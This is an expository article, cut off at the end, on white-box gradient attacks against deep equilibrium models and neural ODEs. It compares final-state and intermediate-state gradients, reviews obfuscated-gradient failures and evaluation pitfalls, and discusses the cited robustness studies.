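# Averaging Gradients Across Solver Iterations in White-Box Attacks, and Whether It Beats Attacking a Single Point

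## What is an iterative model, and how does a gradient attack on it work?

An iterative model is a neural network that repeatedly applies the same update to a hidden state, the list of numbers that carries the computation. An ordinary network instead passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers. A numerical solver usually controls the updates, and each update is one solver iteration. The model computes its answer from the final state, the one at which the solver stops. Every earlier state is an intermediate state.

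In a gradient attack, an attacker who knows the network computes how its error changes with each number in the input, then shifts the input in the direction that increases the error. An ordinary network has one natural gradient to use, but in an iterative model the attacker can take a gradient at the final state, at one intermediate state, or at many. A single-point attack uses the gradient at one chosen state at every step of the attack. An averaged-gradient attack, or gradient ensemble, uses the sum or mean of gradients from several states. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, tried both on deep equilibrium models, a family of iterative models that solve directly for the state at which further updates change nothing.

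### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example for images as an altered image that is close to the original under some measure of distance and that the classifier gives a label other than the true one.

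The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how far the altered image can be from the original. Under the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single number in the image, the budget limits each number separately. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, stores each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, so the usual budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most 8 levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once.

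Real attackers rarely face such a simple limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that this setting is "highly limited", but argue that a model that fails in it will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. It depends on both the model and the attack, and for a given model, a stronger attack gives a lower figure. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. Evaluators want to know the accuracy under the best attack that the budget allows, but for most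 networks nobody can compute it exactly. Each measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while in a black-box attack the attacker can at most send the model inputs and observe its outputs. People who evaluate defences usually give the attacker white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works.

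A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it and use only the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. A competent white-box attack should therefore do at least as well as any black-box attack on the same model.

An attacker with full knowledge of a defence must still use that knowledge to design an attack for that particular defence, which is called an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose creators had already tried to evaluate them adaptively. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that adapting an attack cannot be automated. For an iterative model, adapting the attack includes deciding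 which states to take gradients from.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Write L(x, y) for the model's loss on input x with true label y. Starting from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it, PGD repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here ∇ₓL is the input gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each number in the image changes, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range. The attack is called a descent because it descends on the negative of the loss, which increases the loss itself. Yang and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 when they trained their models on adversarial examples. Ten such steps could move a colour value 20 levels from where it started, but the projection limits the change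 to 8.

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps only its direction, and the reason lies in the shape of the ℓ∞ budget. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by approximately

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ are the entries of the gradient. The budget limits each δᵢ to the range from −ε to +ε and places no limit on their total. The attacker can therefore choose every δᵢ independently, and the best choice is always to go to the edge of the range: +ε where gᵢ is positive, −ε where it is negative. An entry of 0.001 earns the same full movement as an entry of 0.9, because spending budget on one pixel takes nothing from another.

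Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and based a one-step attack on it, the fast gradient sign method. They also explained why tiny changes do so much damage. If the gradient entries have average size m, the loss rises by about ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs n even if the change to each input stays the same size. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the rise is roughly 96m.

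The ℓ∞ step uses only the sign of the gradient at each colour value, so summing several gradients gives the same step as taking their mean. At any given step, replacing a single gradient with an average changes the attack only at colour values where the average has a different sign.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only the gradient of the loss would do much better. The conjecture concerns networks where the gradient is a reliable guide, and even there the details of the attack matter. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and usual loss function.

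Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks (two PGD variants that set their own step size, a third white-box attack and the Square attack) and counts an input as robust only if all four fail on it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced the last of these, which changes randomly placed square patches of the image and uses the model's output scores but no gradients. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, the robust accuracy of 13 of them fell by more than 10% from the reported figure. AutoAttack runs its four attacks separately, whereas a gradient ensemble combines gradients inside every step of one attack.

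### From repeated layers to a fixed point

Take a network in which every layer has the same weights and receives the original input again alongside the output of the layer before. Its hidden state evolves as

zₙ = f(zₙ₋₁; x)

where f is the shared layer. In many such weight-tied networks each further layer changes the state less than the one before it. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, took this observation to its limit. If the state settles, it settles at a fixed point z* that satisfies

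z* = f(z*; x)

and a network that finds z* gives the answer of an infinitely deep stack while storing the weights of a single layer. A network that takes its output from such a point is a deep equilibrium model, or DEQ.

The map f may have no fixed point, or more than one. If f is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some constant below one, then applying it repeatedly leads to the same z* from any starting state. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that the number of iterations depends on how strongly f contracts and how hard the input is. "Monotone" equilibrium models guarantee a fixed point by restricting the layer. General equilibrium models, the kind that Yang and colleagues attacked, do not guarantee one.

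Plain repetition of f is the simplest way to look for z*, and often a slow one. Bai and colleagues recast the search as root-finding. Define the residual

g(z; x) = f(z; x) − z

which is zero exactly at a fixed point. Newton's method finds such a zero by using the Jacobian of g, the matrix of its derivatives, to predict where the residual will vanish. Inverting that matrix at each iteration would cost too much in a large network. Broyden's method keeps a cheap running estimate B of the inverse and corrects it after each move by comparing how far the state moved with how much the residual changed. Its update is

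zₙ₊₁ = zₙ − αB·g(zₙ; x)

with α now the solver's own step size. The search stops when the residual falls below a tolerance, or when the solver reaches its maximum number of iterations. In the second event the state it returns may not be a fixed point at all.

As a one-dimensional example, let f(z; x) = 0.5z + x. Solving z = 0.5z + x gives z* = 2x. Plain repetition from zero passes through x, 1.5x, 1.75x and 1.875x, halving the remaining distance to 2x each time. Broyden's method with full steps also moves to x first, which changes the residual by −0.5x. It uses this change to calculate the slope and reaches 2x at its second iteration.

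*Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) reports a 94-million-parameter model that outperformed a conventional 110-million-parameter transformer on a standard language-modelling test. *Equivariant Deep Equilibrium Models for Imaging Inverse Problems* (Mehta, Kitichotkul and colleagues, 2025) uses equilibrium models to reconstruct CT and MRI scans. *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simple update can represent increasingly complex functions as the number of iterations grows, and tests the idea on problems including scientific computing and language-model reasoning.

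### The equilibrium gradient

To run PGD on an equilibrium model, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to x, and x affects the loss through z*. Backpropagation, the usual method, would store every solver iteration and work backwards through them all. Bai and colleagues avoided this with implicit differentiation, which needs only the equation that z* satisfies.

Treat z* as a function of x and differentiate both sides of z* = f(z*; x). On the right, x acts twice, once directly and once through z*:

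dz*/dx = (∂f/∂z)(dz*/dx) + ∂f/∂x

Collect the terms in dz*/dx and solve:

dz*/dx = (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x

The chain rule then gives the equilibrium gradient:

dL/dx = (∂L/∂z)(I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x

where I is the identity matrix and every derivative takes its value at z*. The intermediate states z₁, z₂ and so on appear nowhere in the formula, and neither does the solver's estimate B. Two solvers that reach the same z* by different routes produce the same gradient. In the words of Bai and colleagues, the method differentiates "without regard for the solution path".

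For f = 0.5z + x, the derivative of f is 0.5 with respect to z and 1 with respect to x. The formula gives 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, which matches the derivative of z* = 2x. Expanding the inverse as a series gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which also sums to 2. Each term carries the gradient back through one more copy of the layer, so the equilibrium gradient is the gradient of an infinitely deep network with every layer evaluated at the fixed point z*.

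In a real network the matrix is far too large to invert. Software instead solves a second fixed-point equation,

u = (∂f/∂z)ᵀu + (∂L/∂z)ᵀ

and multiplies the solution u by (∂f/∂x)ᵀ to obtain the input gradient. This backward solve starts afresh from z* and can use a different solver from the forward one. Because it needs none of the earlier states, memory use stays constant however many iterations the forward solver took. Bai and colleagues measured memory savings of up to 88% in training.

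The derivation assumed that z* = f(z*; x). Suppose the solver in the scalar example uses plain repetition and stops after three iterations, at 1.75x. The model's actual output then has derivative 1.75, but the formula still gives 2. McCallum and colleagues therefore treat the finite computation as the real model and the implicit gradient as an approximation to its gradient. The error doesn't affect an ℓ∞ attack in this example, because 1.75 and 2 have the same sign. With thousands of inputs and a nonlinear f, the formula also evaluates derivatives at the wrong point, and some of the signs can be wrong. An attacker can instead compute an unrolled gradient by running a few more iterations from a chosen state and backpropagating through them.

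### When gradients mislead the attacker

Gradient obfuscation occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Croce and Hein give an example caused by large scores. A classifier turns raw scores, one per class, into probabilities. If the scores are large enough, the probability of the correct class rounds to one, and the gradient of the usual loss then rounds to zero. In one published CIFAR-10 model this happened to almost every entry of the gradient, and PGD accomplished little. Dividing all the scores by a constant made the attack effective again without changing any of the model's decisions.

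Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They sorted the causes into three types. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, either by design or through numerical error. Stochastic gradients vary with random choices the defence makes at test time. Attackers handle these with expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over the random draws. Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very deep computation, often in a defence that repeatedly feeds a network's output back in as input. An iterative model also has this structure, and a solver that stops before reaching the fixed point can give an incorrect gradient, so the model's designer may obfuscate gradients unintentionally.

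The same authors list behaviours that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has strictly more to work with.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some inputs. With unlimited changes, any classifier should fall to zero accuracy.
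- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not produce a much higher success rate.

They caution that a model showing none of these signs could still have misleading gradients. A strong positive result is harder to dismiss, and Yang and colleagues obtained one from an equilibrium model whose solver ran for only eight iterations. The model classified 78.24% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under ten-step PGD with the equilibrium gradient, its accuracy was 79.97%, slightly higher than with no attack, and with a thousand steps it was 80.10%. The Square attack, which uses no gradient, reduced it to 5.95%.

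## Why can a model look robust when only its final state is attacked?

The equilibrium model that scored 79.97% under PGD and 5.95% under Square had never reached an equilibrium. Yang and colleagues measured how far each of its states was from a fixed point with the relative error

‖f(z; x) − z‖ / ‖f(z; x)‖

In this model the error stayed above 0.75 through all eight solver iterations, so each application of f still changed the state by an amount comparable to the size of the state itself. The equilibrium gradient applies at a point that the solver did not find, and PGD made no progress by following it.

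Yang and colleagues also found a different problem in models whose solvers do converge. PGD succeeds against their final state, but some intermediate states still lead to the right answer on many of the altered images. The researchers call both problems gradient obfuscation, but the causes and remedies differ, and the name fits the convergence failure much better than the resistance of intermediate states.

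### When the solver does not converge

The models had 10 million parameters, about as many as ResNet-18, a common image classifier. All went through adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the current network at every step and trains it on the resulting images. Yang and colleagues trained some models with the equilibrium gradient and others with an unrolled gradient, and they created each model's adversarial images with the same gradient they used to train it.

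Switching from the equilibrium gradient to an unrolled one, without changing the eight-iteration model, cuts the model's robust accuracy from 79.97% to 37.07%. A thousand steps bring it to 36.39%, still six times the figure under Square. The unrolled gradient is also wrong here, because it treats its starting state as a constant and so ignores how the first eight iterations depended on the image. The resulting error can be large far from a fixed point, but it is small near a fixed point of a contraction, because each further iteration shrinks the influence of the starting state. Backpropagating through the eight solver iterations would avoid the approximation, but Yang and colleagues do not report such an attack.

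They did retrain the model with more iterations. The attacks below are ten-step PGD on the final state.

| Iterations, forward / backward | No attack | PGD, equilibrium gradient | PGD, unrolled gradient | Training speed, images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 7 | 78.24% | 79.97% | 37.07% | 28.3 |
| 18 / 20 | 73.16% | 39.92% | 40.00% | 22.3 |
| 30 / 30 | 81.17% | 41.51% | 37.12% | 7.6 |
| 50 / 50 | 73.51% | 37.29% | 36.70% | 5.3 |

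With 18 iterations the solver converges, accuracy under attack differs by no more than a tenth of a percentage point between the two gradients, and the false 80% accuracy disappears. Square now leaves 47.20% of images correctly classified, so it is weaker than PGD, as expected. The extra iterations also changed the model's robustness itself. Under the best attack reported on each model, accuracy is 39.92% with 18 iterations and 5.95% with eight, although attacks using only the equilibrium gradient would rank the models in the opposite order.

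Adversarial training probably caused this reversal. It favours any weights that make the training attack fail, whether the network is robust or its gradients are useless to the attack. Once the gradients stop working, the training images are barely adversarial and the network learns little from them. Yang and colleagues made the problem worse by keeping the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under a PGD attack that used the same gradient as training. This selection rule favours checkpoints with misleading gradients.

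Penalizing the size of ∂f/∂z during training, which should help the solver converge, did not fix the eight-iteration model. Yang and colleagues tried six penalty strengths, and the relative error stayed above 0.6 in every case. Square reduced accuracy more than PGD did in all six models. The smallest gap was 16 points (32.54% under Square against 48.71% under PGD), and the gap at the strongest penalty was 62.5 points (2.72% against 65.22%). For the model with the strongest penalty, they also tracked the spectral radius of ∂f/∂z during training. The spectral radius is the size of the largest eigenvalue, and it must be below one for repeatedly applying f to converge. From about the 65th checkpoint it rose far above one, while accuracy under PGD exceeded 60%.

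Training with the unrolled gradient worked much better. The spectral radius stayed near or below one, and eight iterations brought the relative error down to 0.04. The model's accuracy was 48.03% under PGD with the equilibrium gradient, 42.67% under PGD with the unrolled gradient, and 45.34% under Square.

An evaluator can catch a convergence failure by computing the relative error. The evaluator should compute it on both clean and attacked images, because a solver that converges on a clean image may fail to converge on the attacked version.

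### Three readouts

Every state of an equilibrium model has the same shape, so the layer that turns the final state into class scores also accepts any other state. A defender can therefore choose among three readouts without retraining the network:

- The final readout takes the prediction from the state at which the solver stops.
- The early readout takes it from one fixed earlier state, such as the third.
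- The averaged readout takes it from the mean of all the states that the solver passes through.

All three used 3.77 GB of memory in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, because averaging requires only a running sum.

They aimed PGD at the final state and measured how accurate each intermediate state was on the altered images. In every model that converged, the best intermediate state was more accurate than the final one, which they called the robustness accumulation effect. The figures below are for PGD with the equilibrium gradient, and "early" means the best intermediate state.

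| Training gradient, forward iterations | Final, no attack | Early, no attack | Final, under PGD | Early, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, 18 | 73.16% | 72.02% | 39.92% | 51.44% |
| Equilibrium, 30 | 81.17% | 87.72% | 41.51% | 65.22% |
| Equilibrium, 50 | 73.51% | 86.98% | 37.29% | 74.04% |
| Unrolled, 8 | 78.03% | 79.57% | 48.03% | 54.01% |

Among the models trained with the equilibrium gradient, the accuracy gap between the early and final states under attack grows from 12 points to 24 and then 37 as the iterations increase. With 50 iterations, part of the gap exists before any attack, since the early state is 13 points more accurate on clean images. But the early state also keeps 85% of its clean accuracy under PGD, compared with 51% for the final state.

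Yang and colleagues chose the early state in a way that makes it look more robust than it is. They picked the state that did best on a separate set of images under this same attack on the final state, so they selected the state that attack affects least.

A model that always answers from its final state gains nothing from the effect, because it is wrong whenever the attack changes the final answer, even if the third state would have given the right one. The 50-iteration model with its usual readout has a robust accuracy of at most 37%. The 74% belongs to a different classifier, which uses the early readout and matters only if a defender can use it. A defender who switched to that readout and tested it with the standard attack could report 74% in good faith and be badly wrong. If the defender could also change the readout after the attacker had committed to an image, that image would have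 to fool several states at once, and combining their gradients would be a natural approach.

### Obfuscation, or an attack on the wrong target?

Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to the solver. The equilibrium gradient bypasses the solver's intermediate states, so in their view an attacker who uses it has only partial access to the model. They therefore take the resistance of those states as a sign of obfuscated gradients.

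A simpler explanation is that the early and final readouts are two classifiers that share weights, and an image altered to fool one classifier often fails to fool another. On this account, the attacker used the final readout's gradient instead of the early readout's, which was not hidden.

Three of their own results favour the simpler explanation. When they attacked the early state of the 50-iteration model, that state's accuracy fell to 12.44%, while the final state kept 70.52%. Attacks on either state therefore fail to transfer to the other, and the 70.52% does not show that the final state has obfuscated gradients. The attack also could not have reduced the early state's accuracy to 12.44% if the gradients there were useless.

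The Square results support the same conclusion. In the converged models, PGD beats Square on the final state, so the gradient there is informative. Yang and colleagues still count these models as obfuscated, based only on their intermediate states.

The third result comes from a model with no adversarial training. PGD on its final state reduced accuracy to 0% at seven of its eight states and to 2% at the first. The equilibrium gradient bypasses the solver's intermediate states in this model too, so if the solver protected those states, it should have protected them here. The difference comes from adversarial training, which leaves the attacker with weaker perturbations that are more specific to the state they target. Without it, an attack on one state is strong enough to break them all.

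An inaccurate backward solve doesn't explain the effect either. In the model trained with unrolled gradients, raising the backward iterations from 7 to 20 lowered the accuracy of both the final and the early state by only about one point.

Yang and colleagues also suggest that early states are less distorted because every iteration receives the altered image again and adds to the damage. In the scalar example f(z; x) = 0.5z + x, changing the input by δ shifts successive states by δ, 1.5δ and 1.75δ, but the states themselves grow in the same proportion, so the relative distortion is constant. If early states were more robust in general, they would also resist attacks aimed at them, and this one does not, as the 12.44% result shows.

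The word "obfuscation" is partly justified in practice. Software for equilibrium models usually runs the solver without recording its operations, so an evaluator who relies on it gets no correct gradient for an early readout, which is what Athalye and colleagues call a shattered gradient. But an attacker with full access can record the solver's iterations, which are mostly ordinary arithmetic, or estimate the missing gradient. The remedy is to attack the readout that the model uses. Comparing Square with a gradient attack, both on the early readout, would test the authors' view directly, but the separate Square results they list are for the final state.

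### Neural ODEs and adaptive steps

A neural ODE also iterates, but it stops at a set time instead of at a fixed point. Its hidden state follows a differential equation,

dz/dt = g(z, t)

where g is a neural network. The state starts at a value z(0) that depends on the input, and the model takes its answer from z(T), where T is the time horizon. A numerical solver advances the state in steps of size h. The simplest solver, Euler's method, computes

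z(t + h) = z(t) + h · g(z(t), t)

and with h = 1 this is the same as one block of a ResNet.

Adaptive solvers choose the step size h at each step. The usual choice, dopri5, makes a fourth-order and a fifth-order estimate of each step and divides their difference by a tolerance to get the error. If the error is at most one, it accepts the step; otherwise it retries with a smaller h. Either way, it multiplies h by roughly (1/error)^(1/5) for the next attempt. The step sizes therefore depend on the input, so an attacker who alters the image also alters the steps the solver takes.

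Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, proposed a defence and then refuted it. They designed an ODE block with weights in mirrored pairs, W and −Wᵀ, and proved it stable, meaning that a small enough change in the input causes only a small change in the output, however long the integration runs. They replaced the first layer of a ten-layer ResNet with one such block and trained the network on clean images only. For comparison, they trained a plain ten-layer ResNet with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the outputs for the clean and the altered image. The perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.031, about 8/255.

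| Attack | ResNet with ODE block, ordinary training | ResNet with TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.57% | 76.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 62.35% | 45.24% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 55.43% | 44.70% |
| CW | 0% | 39.77% |
| SPSA | 11.68% | 65.97% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) uses gradients of a loss based on the margin between class scores. SPSA estimates a direction from how the scores respond to random changes in the input, without using the model's gradients. The ODE network is well ahead under PGD but behind under CW and SPSA, so its apparent robustness was false.

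To find the cause, Huang and colleagues trained a separate copy of a larger network with each solver. Robust accuracy under PGD was 0% with Euler's method or a fixed-step Runge–Kutta method. With dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.1, it was 71.20% after 20 PGD steps and 63.20% after 1,000. Two other adaptive solvers gave between 58% and 67% after 20 steps. Ordinary neural ODEs without the mirrored weights also scored 0% with fixed-step solvers, but 42.69% with dopri5, falling to 13.14% after 1,000 PGD steps. They concluded that adaptive step sizes disturb the gradients and so mask them from PGD.

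The evidence that the robustness is false is stronger than the evidence that adaptive step sizes cause it. Step sizes did vary more at a looser tolerance, as this explanation predicts. Over 1,000 PGD iterations, the end of the first step moved from 0.262 to 0.244 at a tolerance of 0.1, but only from 0.097 to 0.094 at 0.001. Yet tightening dopri5's tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 lowered robust accuracy only from 71.20% to 63.87%, far from the 0% of the fixed-step networks, and the other adaptive solvers showed no steady trend. The fixed-step solvers also used a step size of 1, so they differed from the adaptive solvers in how finely they stepped as well as in whether they adapted.

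The CW result is harder to fit with this explanation. CW also takes its gradient through the adaptive solver, and it reduced the ODE network's accuracy to 0%, so gradients through the solver must carry enough information for a successful attack. CW differs from PGD in its loss, which suggests that PGD's usual loss was part of the problem, as it was for the model with very large scores, where Croce and Hein fixed the problem by rescaling. Huang and colleagues did not test PGD with a margin loss, which would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the solver.

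Yang and colleagues cite this work as a parallel to robustness accumulation, but it is more like their unconverged model. In both cases, the attack and the readout use the same final state, and a gradient-free attack does far better than PGD.

### Does a longer time horizon explain it?

A rival explanation is that neural ODEs really are robust. Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020), in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, trained a neural ODE on CIFAR-10 with dopri5 and a time horizon of 500. Its accuracy was 69.94% on clean images and 59.15% under 40-step PGD at 8/255, while the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell to 0%.

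They supported the result with a bound on how far a perturbation can spread. If g changes by at most K times the change in the state, then a perturbation of size ε in the input moves the output by at most

e^(KT) · ε

when the steps are small enough. This bound gets worse as the horizon grows. For K = 1 the factor is about 2.7 at a horizon of 1 and about 2.7 × 10⁴³ at a horizon of 100, so at 500 the theorem offers no practical protection.

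Their measurements also show one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list, because accuracy under a one-step attack barely fell when the budget rose from 8/255 (60.70%) to 20/255 (60.67%). They also tried the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's decisions. It starts from a heavily altered image that the model misclassifies and gradually moves it closer to the original. With 1,000 queries per attack, it had almost no effect on handwritten digits, but they concede that the neural ODE seems to fail on CIFAR-10.

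Chu, Wei and colleagues (2022) disputed the masking explanation in *Improving Neural ODEs via Knowledge Distillation*. Neural ODEs with a horizon of 1 were less robust than a ResNet, even though they used an adaptive solver. Among networks trained to imitate a ResNet's output probabilities, those with a horizon of 100 resisted PGD up to a budget of 20/255, and those with a horizon of 1 only up to 8/255. Chu and colleagues concluded that the robustness comes from the horizon "rather than obfuscated gradients".

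The result at a horizon of 1 shows that an adaptive solver alone is not enough to make a network look robust. It does not show that the robustness at longer horizons is real, because the solver may degrade the gradient more over a longer integration. Only an attack that does not depend on the gradient could distinguish real robustness from the effect of a degraded gradient, and the 2022 experiments used PGD and a momentum variant of it, which both depend on the gradient.

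The two papers' results also conflict. Each reports a network with a horizon of 500 and a clean accuracy of 69.94%, yet robust accuracy at 8/255 is 59.15% in the earlier paper and 25.07% in the later one. The earlier attack took 40 steps of 0.01, while the later paper's formula gives ten steps of 1/255, so the shorter attack with smaller steps lowered accuracy far more. Differences in training or data preparation may explain some of the gap, but unreliable gradients would also produce a gap in this direction.

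### Later evidence

*Robust Prototypical Few-Shot Organ Segmentation with Regularized Neural-ODEs* (2022) offers another possible source of real robustness, a geometric one, alongside the masking account. It argues that two solutions of the same differential equation can never cross, so neighbouring solutions confine the path of a perturbed input. This is a severe restriction when the state is a single number. But in a space of thousands of dimensions, paths can pass around each other without crossing, so the constraint does little to limit where a perturbed image ends up. It also doesn't explain the 0% under CW.

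A re-test of the SODEF defence bears more directly on the dispute. SODEF, proposed in 2021, feeds the features of an adversarially trained classifier into a neural ODE designed to settle at stable equilibrium points. Kang and colleagues, who proposed it, reported 57.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 53.69% for the classifier alone. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) avoided the ODE's gradients. They attacked the original classifier with a strong form of PGD under three losses, then tested SODEF on the resulting images. On 1,000 test images, robust accuracy was 52.2% with SODEF and 53.9% without it.

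The SODEF paper also included a transfer attack, but used AutoAttack to generate the images. AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example, so most of the transferred images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues repeated this flawed test and got 60.9%. Their better attack shows that the ODE layer added no robustness, but does not show whether adaptive steps, the loss or the horizon had made the layer look useful.

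Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, accept the finding of Huang and colleagues but caution that masking may explain the robustness "partially or entirely". They use proofs instead of attacks. An ordinary adaptive solver can choose from a continuous range of step sizes, which leaves too many possible paths to check. Their solver can only keep the step size or multiply or divide it by a fixed whole number, so the number of possible paths is finite. Their method merges paths that reach the same time with the same step size, then bounds the output for every input within the budget. This guarantee does not depend on any attacker's gradient. They tested the method on small greyscale images and medical time series, so it does not settle the argument over CIFAR-10. Settling it would require testing networks with short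 and long horizons, each with fixed and adaptive solvers, under a strong gradient-free attack, and none of these papers reports the full comparison.

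## How are gradients computed at intermediate iterations and then averaged?

Attacking the intermediate states of an equilibrium model requires an input gradient at each state, but the equilibrium gradient applies only to the final one. The exact input gradient at an earlier state zₙ is the derivative of L(zₙ, y), the loss the model would have if the solver stopped there. Computing it requires backpropagating through every solver iteration up to n, including the updates to Broyden's estimate B, so memory use grows with n.

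Yang and colleagues use two estimates that take less computation. The simultaneous adjoint runs the backward calculation alongside the solver and updates it at every iteration. The unrolled estimator starts from zₙ, applies the layer a few more times and backpropagates only through those extra applications. Both estimators produce a vector for each state, and the attacker can use one of these vectors or add them up.

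### The simultaneous adjoint

The equilibrium gradient requires the solution, at z*, of the backward equation

u = (∂f/∂z)ᵀu + (∂L/∂z)ᵀ

The solution u, called the adjoint, measures how much the loss would change if a small constant perturbation were added to the layer's output at every iteration. The simultaneous adjoint is computed while the solver is still running. It starts from u₀ = 0 when the solver starts from z₀ = 0, and at each iteration it uses the current state zₙ in place of z* in the equation. The idea comes from neural ODEs, where the gradient is computed by solving a second differential equation.

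Each iteration first measures how far uₙ is from solving the equation at zₙ:

vₙ = (∂f/∂z)ᵀuₙ + (∂L/∂z)ᵀ − uₙ

It then corrects uₙ with the solver's own matrix:

uₙ₊₁ = uₙ − βBₙvₙ

where β is a step size. The gradient estimate for state n is

Gₙ = (∂f/∂x)ᵀuₙ

with every derivative taken at zₙ.

Reusing B makes sense because the two problems share a matrix. The Jacobian of the solver's residual is ∂f/∂z − I, and the backward equation involves its transpose. Broyden's method starts with B₀ = −I. If Δz is the latest change in the state and Δg the resulting change in the residual, it sets

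Bₙ₊₁ = Bₙ + (Δz − BₙΔg)ΔzᵀBₙ / (ΔzᵀBₙΔg)

which guarantees Bₙ₊₁Δg = Δz, so the new matrix correctly accounts for the move the solver has just made. Strictly, a Newton-type step on the backward equation calls for the transpose of B. Yang and colleagues write B itself, which is the same only when B is symmetric, as it is at the start.

The estimate at z₀ is zero because u₀ = 0. The next adjoint is u₁ = β(∂L/∂z)ᵀ, with the loss gradient taken at z₀. In general, uₙ depends on the states from z₀ to zₙ₋₁, so it lags one iteration behind zₙ, the state it is paired with.

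To see what β does, suppose that B were always the exact (transposed) inverse. The update would then become

uₙ₊₁ = (1 − β)uₙ + βtₙ

where tₙ is the exact solution of the backward equation at zₙ. The adjoint is therefore a running average of such solutions, and each one loses a fraction β of its weight with every further iteration. Yang and colleagues give values of 0.5 and 0.05. After eight iterations the weights add up to 99.6% with β = 0.5, but to only 34% with β = 0.05, because the average started from zero. The shortfall makes u shorter without turning it, and the sign step of an ℓ∞ attack ignores length. A small β has another effect that the sign step does not remove. It spreads each Gₙ over many states, so the attacker is already averaging before adding any of the Gₙ together.

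### When the adjoint converges

If the solver converges to z*, then tₙ converges to the true adjoint u*, and the distance from uₙ to u* is multiplied by about 1 − β at each iteration. Yang and colleagues therefore prove that uₙ converges to u* for 0 < β < 1, assuming that the solver converges and that B approaches the true inverse Jacobian.

The assumption about B is demanding. In *SHINE*, Ramzi, Mannel and colleagues (2021) show that it holds if the solver's steps keep covering every direction of the state space. They call this condition a strong assumption that is debatable in practice, and cite earlier numerical experiments in which Broyden's method violated it every time. The size of the state alone makes the condition implausible here. The state in their CIFAR-10 model has 50,000 dimensions, and each solver iteration corrects B along a single direction, so after 50 iterations B still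 equals −I on almost the whole space.

When B equals −I, the update reduces to uₙ₊₁ = uₙ + βvₙ, a damped repetition of the backward equation. This converges if f is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies differences between states by a factor below one. But Ramzi and colleagues estimated a factor of about 230 for the layer of a standard CIFAR-10 equilibrium model.

Yang and colleagues say they do not need uₙ to converge, since they use it only to choose a direction of attack. That is reasonable as long as the attack works, but if it fails, the evaluator must try something else to tell whether the model is robust or the estimate is poor.

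### Joint solving and SHINE

Two related methods also save work by combining calculations that an ordinary attack keeps apart.

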